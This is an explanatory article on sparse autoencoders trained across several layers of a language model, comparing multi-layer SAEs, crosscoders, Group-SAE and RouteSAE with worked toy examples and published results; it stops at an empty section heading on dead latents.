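# Sparse autoencoders trained across several layers, and whether their features reflect the model's organisation

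## What a sparse autoencoder does and why layers are pooled

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this is written in French", so that a person can see what the model represents at a given point. An SAE usually covers just one of a language model's many layers, but some researchers train a single dictionary on many layers together, compare its entries across layers and sort them into groups. These groups resemble a map of how the model is organised, but it is an open question how far they reflect the model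 itself.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It first turns every token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer combines attention, which brings in information from other tokens, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

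Neither part overwrites the vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process, each part reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running vector at a token position is the *residual stream*. After layer n it equals the token's starting vector h₀ plus every attention output a and every MLP output m so far:

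hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. A network's *activations* are the values it computes on a particular input. Below, "activation" usually means the residual stream vector at one token and one layer.

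Much interpretability work assumes that a property the model represents, called a *feature*, corresponds to a direction in this space of vectors. A classic example from word vectors is that king minus man plus woman gives queen. But a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model seems to need far more features than that. Chris Olah noted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a dictionary of 13 million entries for the AI company's model Claude covered some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops there. Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

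The *superposition* hypothesis holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number carries two features, each either on or off. The number is +1 when only the first is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither is. A readout that treats negative values as zero recovers the first feature, and the same readout with the sign flipped recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because +1 and −1 cancel. If each feature is on for one token in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on for one token in ten thousand. Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart, though if all three are on equally, they sum to zero and no readout can distinguish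 this from all three being off. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that nearly all features are off on any one token.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such mixed neurons can arise without superposition, and that dictionary methods can recover interpretable entries even when it is absent.

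### From an activation to a short list of latents

An SAE is meant to separate the overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer, 512 numbers per token, using eight billion examples and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Each entry is called a *latent*, a neutral term used because the entry may not match a feature of the model.

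The *encoder* comes first. It multiplies the activation x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset, which yields one score per latent. A sparsity rule then turns most of the scores into zeros, and the surviving scores are the latent activations z. The *decoder* holds one direction d for each latent, its decoder vector. It multiplies each direction by that latent's activation and adds the results to a constant vector b:

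x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all these weights so that the reconstruction x̂ comes close to x. Nobody tells the SAE which properties to look for.

There are two common ways to impose sparsity. The older one adds a penalty, called L1, to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily activity is penalised. Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents, but that count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Decoder vectors usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match. The newer rule, *TopK*, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. Negative scores also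 become zero, even if they are among the k largest.

A made-up example illustrates both TopK and the L1 penalty. The residual stream has two dimensions, and three latents have decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). All offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its decoder vector with the activation. For the activation (3, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and −2.6. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the first latent, so the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), which is off by 1 in the second coordinate. With k = 2, TopK also keeps the second latent, and the reconstruction is exact. Under an L1 penalty with λ = 1, the latent activations that minimise the loss are 2.5 and 0.5 instead of 3 and 1, because lowering them to these values reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. This downward bias, known as shrinkage, is one reason many researchers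 moved to TopK and similar rules.

*L0* and *FVU* measure how well an SAE does. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually given as an average. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Suppose the dataset is the activations (3, 1), (0, 3) and (−3, −4). Their mean is (0, 0), and their squared distances from it are 10, 9 and 25, which total 44. With k = 1, the toy dictionary reproduces the second and third exactly and misses the first by 1, so L0 is 1 and FVU is 1/44, about 0.023. With k = 2, it also reproduces the first exactly. The other two don't change, because their remaining scores are zero or negative. FVU falls to zero, and the average L0 rises to 4/3. Real dictionaries face the same trade-off between using few latents and reconstructing activations accurately.

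A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can be misleading because FVU gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

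The remaining number measures how the error affects the model. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the later layers on that, and record how much the prediction loss rises. Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A higher FVU does not always mean a larger rise in loss. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse FVU for Llama 3.2 3B (0.299) than for Gemma 2 2B (0.210), but the replacement raised the loss by only 0.347 in Llama, compared with 1.483 in Gemma. The typical probability that Llama gave to the correct token therefore fell to about 70% of its former value, while Gemma's fell to less than a quarter.

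### Why train one dictionary on several layers

An SAE trained on layer 8 describes only the residual stream after layer 8. In 2024 Lawson and colleagues proposed the multi-layer SAE, which treats each layer's vector as a separate training example. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It encodes the vectors from all of a token's layers together. The two designs differ considerably, but they respond to much the same complaints about training a separate SAE for each layer.

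One objection to training a dictionary on a single layer is that several layers may build a feature jointly. Lindsey and colleagues observe that, because every layer adds to the same sum, two neighbouring layers act almost like parallel branches of one wider layer, except that the earlier one can also influence the later. A computation that needs a single step could then be divided between them, with each layer writing part of the feature. This is called *cross-layer superposition*, and it would be natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. A dictionary fitted to the earlier layer would then capture the feature only partly built. The evidence is only suggestive so far. Many latents in their crosscoder gain and lose strength gradually over the layers, which fits the idea, but would fit equally well if one layer produced the whole feature and the next amplified it.

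A more tangible problem is that per-layer SAEs learn the same feature repeatedly. If a feature stays in the residual stream for ten layers, ten separate SAEs will each use a latent for it. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit, meaning a set of features and the causal links between them. Features 1 and 2 are present at layer L. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, and all three are still present at layer L+4. Per-layer SAEs need 13 latents to describe this: five each for features 1 and 2, and three for feature 3. Most arrows in the resulting diagram show only that a feature at one layer causes itself at the next. An ideal pooled dictionary needs three latents, and the diagram shows only that features 1 and 2 produce feature 3.

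Real models contain this kind of redundancy. On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than 18 per-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents. But they warn that the simplified circuits a pooled dictionary produces probably differ from the model's actual causal process, in which the feature has to persist through every layer in between.

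SAE training is too random for us to train the 18 SAEs separately and match up their latents afterwards, although in principle this should give the same result as pooling the layers. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same layer and the same data with different random starts. They counted a latent as shared if the other dictionary had a decoder vector pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Over whole dictionaries, between 44% and 68% of latents were shared. If a third or more of the latents have no partner in a second dictionary for the same layer, we can learn little about the model from a missing partner at the next layer. Matching by direction is also unreliable because the direction that represents a feature can change with depth.

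It isn't clear that pooling is right either, because a single set of latents for all layers may force together largely unrelated content. Early layers mostly hold the token and its position, while later ones may hold complex properties of the surrounding text. Lawson and colleagues began with a dictionary that encoded all layers jointly, but gave it up partly because the content at a token position changes so much across layers.

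### Where a pattern over layers can come from

Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a single layer and asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did not take a side. The question is harder with several layers because the pattern over depth also needs explaining. For example, a latent in a pooled dictionary might be active from layer 6 to layer 10 whenever the text is a legal contract, and a clustering method might group it with a dozen others.

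The interesting explanation is that the pattern reflects the model's own organisation, meaning that the model has learned to compute something about contracts at layer 6, uses it together with the other members of the group, and removes it after layer 10.

Latents could also be active together because the words they respond to occur together in the text. Contracts are full of "hereby", numbered clauses and capitalised parties, so latents for these would be active together whatever the model does with them. A chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues review, shows how strong such effects can be. The experimenters rebuilt board positions from the latents of a model trained on transcripts of games. At layer 1, where other tests find little information about the board, the rebuilt positions scored 0.52. When they left out pieces on their starting squares, which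 are easy to guess, the score dropped to 0.01.

The residual stream may also explain why a latent is active at several layers. Each layer adds its output to the stream and passes on the sum, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, and Lawson and colleagues found that this similarity increases with model size. A latent that is active at layers 6 and 7 may therefore have received nearly the same vector twice. Copying cannot explain everything, because the decoder vectors in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder changed direction substantially from layer to layer, even where they remained long. Copying alone would have kept their directions the same.

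Finally, the training objective can create structure by itself. TopK limits how many latents can be active but does not penalize large activations, so many different combinations of latents can reconstruct a dominant direction such as PC1 equally well, and each training run produces a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In the five models with the clearest effect, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Groups formed from the most important latents of one such dictionary would therefore mostly reflect that particular run. A latent's spread over layers can be just as misleading. In crosscoders for the model Pythia-410M, *fmxcoders* (2026) reports an average above 7 on a score for how many layers a latent's decoder vectors span, but a much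 lower score for how many layers its activation depends on.

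## Choosing how the layers are combined

When a dictionary covers several layers, its architecture determines whether activity at two of them is assigned to one latent or two. This depends mainly on which weights the layers share. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a feature persists from one layer to the next.

### One direction for all layers

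The multi-layer SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE with an unusual training set. Let xₗ be a token's residual stream vector after layer l. For every layer, Lawson and colleagues compute

zₗ = TopK(E(xₗ − b))

x̂ₗ = b + Dzₗ

where E holds the encoder weights, b is an offset, and the columns of D are the decoder vectors. E, D and b have no layer subscript because all layers share them, so a latent adds the same direction wherever it is active. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 12,000 training examples in a 12-layer model. Nothing in an example marks which layer it came from, or which other examples belong to the same token.

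In this design, features at layers 3 and 9 are the same feature if they lie along the same direction. The idea goes back at least to 2021, when Yun and colleagues fitted a single dictionary to the residual stream of all layers together, though without an autoencoder.

A multi-layer SAE computes its latent activations zₗ separately at each layer, so a researcher can plot a latent's activation against depth for one token, and the plot may differ between tokens. The sparsity limit also applies to each layer separately. With k = 32 in a 12-layer model, a token can have up to 384 active latents, counting a latent again at each layer where it is active. An L0 of 32 is therefore not comparable between a multi-layer SAE and a crosscoder, which has to describe all the layers with its 32 latents.

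### One set of activations for all layers

A crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix and a separate decoder matrix for each layer, but only one list of latent activations per token. For a model with n layers, Lindsey and colleagues define it as

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + Eₙxₙ + c)

x̂ₗ = bₗ + Dₗz

where c and bₗ are offsets, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Here z has no layer subscript. Each latent has a single activation per token, and this activation multiplies a different decoder vector at each layer. What makes a feature at layer 3 the same as a feature at layer 9 is that they occur on the same tokens with proportional strength. Their directions may be completely different.

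Adding up E₁x₁, E₂x₂ and so on gives the same result as joining the layers' vectors end to end and multiplying the long vector by one wide matrix. For a 12-layer model with 768 dimensions, the long vector has 9,216 entries. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a crosscoder in this way, as encoding and reconstructing concatenated representations. Lawson and colleagues first tried essentially this design and dropped it. They called it "feature-stacked", in contrast to their "data-stacked" multi-layer SAE.

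Besides their worry that a token's content changes too much with depth, they had two practical reasons for dropping it. With one set of activations for the whole stack, they could not plot how a latent's activation changes over the layers, which was what they wanted to study. They would also have to run the whole model before computing any latent, which makes the dictionary harder to evaluate by the usual single-layer measures.

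Crosscoder users partly address the first problem by plotting the length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer, which shows where the latent contributes most to the reconstruction. But this profile is the same for every input. If a model detects sarcasm at layer 5 in an easy sentence and at layer 11 in a hard one, a single crosscoder latent cannot show the difference, but a multi-layer SAE latent can if the direction stays the same across the layers.

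### Four cases in two dimensions

A small example shows where the two designs differ. A model has two layers and a two-dimensional residual stream. Each concept is either off or on with strength 1. Most tokens carry no concept, and their vector is (0, 0) at both layers. All offsets are zero. The task is to reconstruct every vector exactly with as few latents as possible.

Suppose a concept keeps its direction, so its tokens have the vector (1, 0) at both layers. The multi-layer SAE and the crosscoder each need one latent. In the multi-layer SAE, that latent has decoder vector (1, 0) and is active at both layers. In the crosscoder, the encoder can take half of the latent's score from each layer, ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and the latent's decoder vector is (1, 0) at both.

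Next, suppose layer 2 rotates the concept by adding (−1, 1), which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). No single direction fits both vectors, so the multi-layer SAE needs one latent for (1, 0), active at layer 1, and another for (0, 1), active at layer 2. The crosscoder still needs only one latent, with decoder vector (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 1) at layer 2.

Suppose two unrelated concepts never occur on the same token. The first is represented as (1, 0) at layer 1, and layer 2 then erases it. The second appears only at layer 2, also as (1, 0). The multi-layer SAE reconstructs both with a single latent. The crosscoder keeps them separate because each of its latents contributes to the two layers in a fixed proportion, and no single proportion fits both concepts.

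In the last case, two distinct concepts always occur together. For example, every Icelandic text in the data might be about fishing, and the model might represent "Icelandic" as (1, 0) at layer 1, then erase it and represent "fishing" as (0, 1) at layer 2. The multi-layer SAE uses two latents, while the crosscoder merges the concepts because it can reconstruct both with one latent.

| Case | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Multi-layer SAE | Crosscoder |
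|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept keeps its direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | One latent | One latent |
| One concept rotates | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Two latents: splits the concept | One latent |
| Two unrelated concepts on different tokens | (1, 0) for the first, (0, 0) for the second | (0, 0) for the first, (1, 0) for the second | One latent: merges the concepts | Two latents |
| Two concepts that always occur together | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Two latents | One latent: merges the concepts |

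The rotating concept and the Icelandic fishing texts produce exactly the same activations, so no dictionary trained on them can distinguish the two cases. The multi-layer SAE gives two latents in both cases and the crosscoder gives one, so each is right in one case and wrong in the other. To tell the cases apart, a researcher could intervene by removing (1, 0) from the vector at layer 1, running layer 2 on the result, and checking whether (0, 1) still appears. If it does, the model has two separate concepts. If it doesn't, layer 2 computes (0, 1) from (1, 0), though whether the result is a new feature or the old one in a new direction is partly a matter of definition.

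When a multi-layer SAE merges unrelated concepts into one latent, the mistake is easier to repair than when a crosscoder does so. The SAE's latent is active at layer 1 on some tokens and at layer 2 on others, so examining the two sets of tokens separately would reveal two different meanings. The merged crosscoder latent has only one activation per token, so its tokens can't be separated by layer in this way.

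The example also shows that the data may not determine a crosscoder's encoder. For the concept that keeps its direction, the encoder could take the whole score from layer 1 without changing the latent's activation on any token. A latent can therefore have long decoder vectors at many layers even though its activation depends on only one layer. *fmxcoders* traces the problem partly to the loss, which scores each layer's reconstruction separately. The loss doesn't reward a latent for representing the same feature at two layers, so a crosscoder may only place features of individual layers in a common coordinate system.

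### How much directions change in real models

Which design makes more mistakes depends on how often features rotate in real models. Most of the evidence for rotation comes from the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model. Some of its latents kept a fairly stable direction over the layers where they were strong, while one example persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Most latents changed direction substantially, though their directions at different layers were still much more alike than chance would predict. Lindsey and colleagues call this change *feature drift*. A crosscoder can follow it because each layer has its own decoder, whereas Yun and colleagues' single dictionary treats a feature that changes direction as a new one.

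A second experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests where the drift might come from. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output, with encoders that read only the residual stream. Based on their decoder lengths, the latents fell into three clear clusters, with some present only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. The shared latents tended to have similar directions in both places, but the correlation was weak and varied a lot. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that an MLP passes on many features with the same content but in a different direction.

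Some of the measured drift may come from merged concepts. As the Icelandic example illustrates, a crosscoder latent that merges two concepts which occur together will also seem to change direction. Merging probably does not explain all of the drift, because two unrelated concepts would usually have unrelated directions, and the measured directions were more alike than that. Lindsey and colleagues also present the work as a preliminary research update.

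On three Pythia models, the largest with 410 million parameters, Lawson and colleagues found that a multi-layer SAE reconstructed each layer about as well as an SAE trained on that layer alone. (They left out the last layer, which mainly holds the model's prediction.) Some researchers think that depth changes the residual stream too much for any shared SAE. A footnote in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) says that a single SAE for all layers "cannot converge to a coherent sparse mapping", but it cites no experiment, and the Pythia results show that the claim is too strong for reconstruction. Accurate reconstruction does not show that a latent has the same meaning at every depth, however, as the two unrelated concepts in the example demonstrate.

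Lawson and colleagues also looked for the opposite failure, in which several latents represent one feature at different layers. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder vectors and did the same for an artificial dictionary that contained noisy copies of each vector, one per layer. The artificial dictionary had a second peak at a similarity of about 0.5, while the real ones had relatively few pairs with large similarities. This is good evidence against near-identical duplicates, but the check cannot detect a feature whose direction rotates between layers. In the example, the two latents for the rotating concept have a cosine similarity of exactly zero.

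They tried to allow for rotation too, with a *tuned lens*. This is a learned linear map for each layer that translates its vectors into the coordinates of the final layer. They applied it before the encoder and inverted it after the decoder:

x′ = x + (Wₗx + bₗ)

If layer 2 rotated the whole residual stream, such a linear map could undo the rotation, and one latent would be enough to represent a concept whose direction had rotated. The map is less suited to features whose directions change independently of one another between layers. A linear map on 1,000 dimensions is determined by what it does to 1,000 independent directions, so if the model has many more features than that, the map cannot correct each one independently. A crosscoder does not have this limit, because it has a separate decoder vector for every latent at every layer.

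### Limiting which layers a latent reads and writes

The basic crosscoder is *acausal*, meaning that its latents can read from any layer and help reconstruct any layer, including earlier ones. A language model computes its layers in order, so a latent can help reconstruct a layer using information that the model only computes later. Suppose a model's vector for "bank" is ambiguous at layer 2 and represents the side of a river only from layer 10. A latent for "river bank" can read that meaning from layer 10 and still add the general direction for "bank" to the reconstruction of layer 2. Its decoder vector at layer 2 would then be long, and its layer profile would wrongly suggest that the model already represented the river meaning at layer 2.

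A *weakly causal* crosscoder rules this out. Lindsey and colleagues assign each latent a single layer s to read from, and let it help reconstruct only layer s and the layers after it:

z = ReLU(e · xₛ + c)

contribution to layer l = z dₗ if l ≥ s, and 0 otherwise

where e is the latent's encoder vector. This is useful for tracing circuits. Say that a latent that reads at layer 10 responds strongly to what another latent, which reads at layer 1, contributes to layer 10. A researcher can attribute the effect to the activity at layer 1 directly, instead of following a chain of latents through the eight layers in between. The restriction has a price. By Lindsey and colleagues' estimate, the weakly causal version lagged behind the acausal one by a factor of three to four in dictionary size. One likely reason is that it handles jointly built features badly. If layers 5 and 6 each write half of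 a feature, a latent that reads at layer 5 has only half of it to go on.

A *strictly causal* crosscoder predicts what later parts of the model will add. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent takes the residual stream at one layer as input and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This version describes what the MLPs compute, but not what attention does.

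Papers define "causal" crosscoders differently. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reads only from the current layer and earlier ones, which would let a latent combine several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the term for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones, and then uses acausal ones. Because usage varies, it is worth checking which layers a published crosscoder reads and writes before interpreting its layer profiles.

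*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The crosscoders have between about 64,000 and one million latents. Because the computing resources needed rise steeply with the number of layers, each crosscoder covers only four, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the largest model). A latent that reads at layer 31 may therefore represent a feature that the model computed at any layer from 17 to 31.

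McDougall and colleagues started these crosscoders from the latents of single-layer SAEs rather than training them from scratch. At first they simply put the latents together, which produced many redundant latents for the same concepts. They then worked from the earliest layer up, and whenever they picked a latent, they excluded the latents at later layers that matched it best, as measured by the dot product between the earlier decoder vector and the later encoder vector. A crosscoder identifies features by the tokens on which they occur, but the starting latents for these ones were chosen by comparing directions. If a feature had rotated between layers 16 and 31, the comparison could miss it and the feature could enter the crosscoder twice. Further training would then have to remove the duplicate.

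Lindsey and colleagues also tested a "convolutional" crosscoder, in which each latent reads from and writes to only a window of K neighbouring layers. It amounts to a set of per-layer SAEs when K = 1 and is the full acausal crosscoder when K equals the number of layers. They hoped some window size would keep most of the full crosscoder's benefit with much less computation, but the loss changed roughly linearly as K grew, and no value stood out. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same amount of computation.

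The steady change as the window widens suggests that the model's features have no typical lifetime. If most lasted for about four layers, widening the window to four should have helped a lot, and widening it further should have helped little. The result would also fit a mixture in which some features last two layers and others last fifteen, as the varied layer profiles in the same study suggest. *fmxcoders* does almost the opposite of using a window, hiding randomly chosen layers from the encoder during training. This favours latents that do not depend on any single layer.

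### One dictionary for each group of neighbouring layers

Researchers usually train multi-layer SAEs and crosscoders to study how features develop with depth. Other designs share dictionaries between layers mainly to save computation. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025), in *Group-SAE*, divide the layers into groups and train one SAE on each. Each SAE works like a multi-layer SAE within its group, with one decoder vector per latent. Nothing connects the latents of one group to those of another.

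The distance between two layers is the angle between their residual stream vectors at the same token, divided by 180 degrees and averaged over ten million tokens. A distance of 0 means the vectors always point in the same direction, and an average angle of 90 degrees gives a distance of 0.5. The grouping method starts with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other, a rule called complete linkage. This prevents a long chain of layers from forming a single group just because each layer resembles the next.

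The remaining choice is the number of groups, G. Ghilardi and colleagues take the largest distance within each group and average these distances over the groups to get the average maximum angular distance, or AMAD. They choose the smallest G for which AMAD is below 0.2. Suppose a model has three layers, with a distance of 0.10 between layers 1 and 2, 0.15 between layers 2 and 3, and 0.25 between layers 1 and 3. Layers 1 and 2 are closest, so they merge first. With two groups, the largest distances are 0.10 and 0 (the second group has only one layer), so AMAD is 0.05. With one group, AMAD would be 0.25, which is above the threshold, so G is 2.

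They tested this on three Pythia models, excluding the last layer of each. The table gives their main results. FVU is averaged over layers, and the loss increase is a percentage of the model's original prediction loss. The last two columns give the FVU of two alternatives that take the same compute to train: groups of nearly equal size, and a smaller SAE for every layer.

| Model | Layers grouped | Group sizes, from first layer to last | Compute saved | FVU | Loss increase | FVU, equal groups | FVU, smaller per-layer SAEs |
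|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 6.01% | 0.114 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 3, 2, 2, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 5.94% | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 2, 3, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 6.43% | 0.189 | 0.188 |

Grouping roughly halved the computation and, compared with full-sized SAEs for every layer, raised FVU by only about 0.015 and the loss increase by only about 0.6 percentage points. Ghilardi and colleagues also had a language model write explanations for 64 latents sampled from each SAE and test how well those explanations predicted the latents' activity. By this measure, the grouped latents were about as interpretable as the ungrouped ones.

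The results give little support for reading the groups as stages of processing in the model. Groups of nearly equal size, chosen without using the model's activations, had an FVU only 0.006 or 0.007 higher. On Pythia-160M they gave a smaller loss increase, 5.40% against 6.01%. If the boundaries between the measured groups marked real breaks, moving them should have worsened the results more. The angles also describe whole activation vectors, so one large component can dominate them while many smaller features appear and disappear.

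The same experiments include the extreme case of one SAE for all the grouped layers, which gave the worst reconstructions. The average angle between the two most dissimilar layers was 81 to 86 degrees, depending on the model, which is nearly a right angle. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAEs did about as well as single-layer ones, but their set-up was different. Ghilardi and colleagues gave every SAE the same total of one billion activations, so an SAE for 23 layers received only about a twenty-third as many from each layer as a per-layer SAE did. Lawson and colleagues trained on the vectors from every layer for each of their billion tokens, and typically used dictionaries four times as large relative to the model's dimension. The poor result for a single SAE may therefore be due as much to having less data and fewer latents per layer as to any incompatibility between the layers.

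### One layer for each token

RouteSAE has a single SAE for many layers but gives it only one layer's vector per token. A small *router* makes the choice. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, add up the token's vectors from all candidate layers, multiply the sum by a learned matrix R to get a score for each layer, and convert the scores into probabilities:

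v = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

p = softmax(Rv)

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, one for each layer. The router picks the layer s with the highest probability pₛ, and a TopK SAE encodes and reconstructs the vector pₛxₛ. Multiplying by pₛ lets training adjust the router, since picking a maximum provides no gradient by itself. Shi and colleagues also describe a soft version that feeds the SAE a weighted sum of all the layers.

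RouteSAE was trained on the middle half of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using about 100 million tokens, and compared with several SAEs trained on layer 11 alone. With 64 active latents, it yielded 22.5% more interpretable latents than the baseline SAE and a 22.3% higher interpretability score. A latent counted as interpretable if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four stored contexts. GPT-4o assigned the scores by rating 100 latents from each dictionary on a scale from 1 to 5.

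A control with a random router sometimes produced more interpretable latents than the learned router, although the number fell faster as the researchers allowed more active latents. Its interpretability scores were higher than those of every single-layer SAE but lower than RouteSAE's. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on several layers, and less from choosing the right one. The comparison with crosscoders is even weaker. The crosscoder yielded only about 200 interpretable latents, but Shi and colleagues had to build their own version without published code, and they suspect that a threshold of 15 is too high for it.

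Shi and colleagues interpret the router's probabilities as showing where activation is likely to peak, but the training loss measures only how well the SAE reconstructs the chosen vector. The router could therefore select a layer because it is easy to reconstruct, even if the token's most distinctive features are stronger elsewhere. However, the router did not simply select the layers that were easiest to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues report that deeper layers are harder to reconstruct, yet the average weights were highest towards both ends of the range of layers and lower in the middle.

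RouteSAE can collect latents for word-level properties, such as units of weight, from shallow layers and latents for sentence patterns, such as "more X than Y", from deep ones in a single dictionary. It cannot show whether a feature persists across layers, because it encodes each token at only one layer. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet optimised for finding cross-layer features.

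### Which design suits which question

| Question | Suitable design | What counts as the same feature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At which layers is a direction in use on a particular token? | Multi-layer SAE | The same direction at any layer | Splits features that rotate and merges unrelated features that share a direction |
| Which activity at different layers goes together, even if its direction changes? | Acausal crosscoder | Occurrence on the same tokens | Merges features that always occur together, and gives each latent one fixed layer profile |
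| At which layer can a feature first be read, and what does it affect later? | Weakly causal crosscoder | Activity at one layer and whatever accompanies it at later layers | Needs more latents and handles jointly built features badly |
| What do the MLPs compute from a feature? | Strictly causal crosscoder | Activity at one layer and the MLP outputs it predicts | Leaves out what attention computes |
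| Do features typically last for a certain number of layers? | Windowed crosscoders of several widths | Occurrence on the same tokens within the window | A steady change in loss could hide a mixture of short and long lifetimes |
| How can SAEs cover every layer at lower cost? | Group-SAE | The same direction within a group | Does not connect features in different groups |
| Which interpretable latents can one dictionary collect from several depths? | RouteSAE | The same direction, at one chosen layer per token | Cannot show whether a feature persists on a token |

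## Training the dictionary and checking its reconstructions

Whichever design they choose, researchers start by running the language model on ordinary text and recording the residual stream at every layer the dictionary is to cover. For most of their multi-layer SAEs, Lawson and colleagues used one billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Each training step used about 131,000 tokens, and every token supplied one vector per layer, so all layers were equally represented. They excluded tokens that only mark the start or end of a text or serve as padding. The vector for the start marker is often unusually long. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which trained a crosscoder on two versions of Gemma 2 2B, also excluded it, to avoid the risk of destabilising training or wasting latents.

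### Putting the layers on one scale

Layers with larger activations have more influence on training, even when every layer contributes the same number of vectors. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that the average length of the residual stream vectors grows with depth. If the activations have a variance of 4 at an early layer and 400 at a late one, and the dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained at each, the squared errors are 0.8 and 80. Lowering the unexplained share at the late layer from 20% to 19% cuts the total error by 4, five times as much as a perfect reconstruction of the early layer would. A dictionary trained on raw squared error will therefore use most of its latents for the late layers.

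Lindsey and colleagues avoid this by normalising each layer's activations separately before training. Lawson and colleagues standardise the vectors to zero mean and unit variance before the encoder reads them. They also train on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) instead of squared error, so that errors are measured relative to the variance.

Scale also affects sparsity if the dictionary has an L1 penalty. The penalty lowers latent activations by the same amount at every layer, so it sets more latents to zero where the vectors are short than where they are long. The forum post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* reports that training on several layers at once gave an L0 on the order of a hundred at some layers and a very different L0 at others. A multi-layer SAE with TopK avoids this problem because it keeps k latents at every layer.

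### Width, sparsity and dead latents

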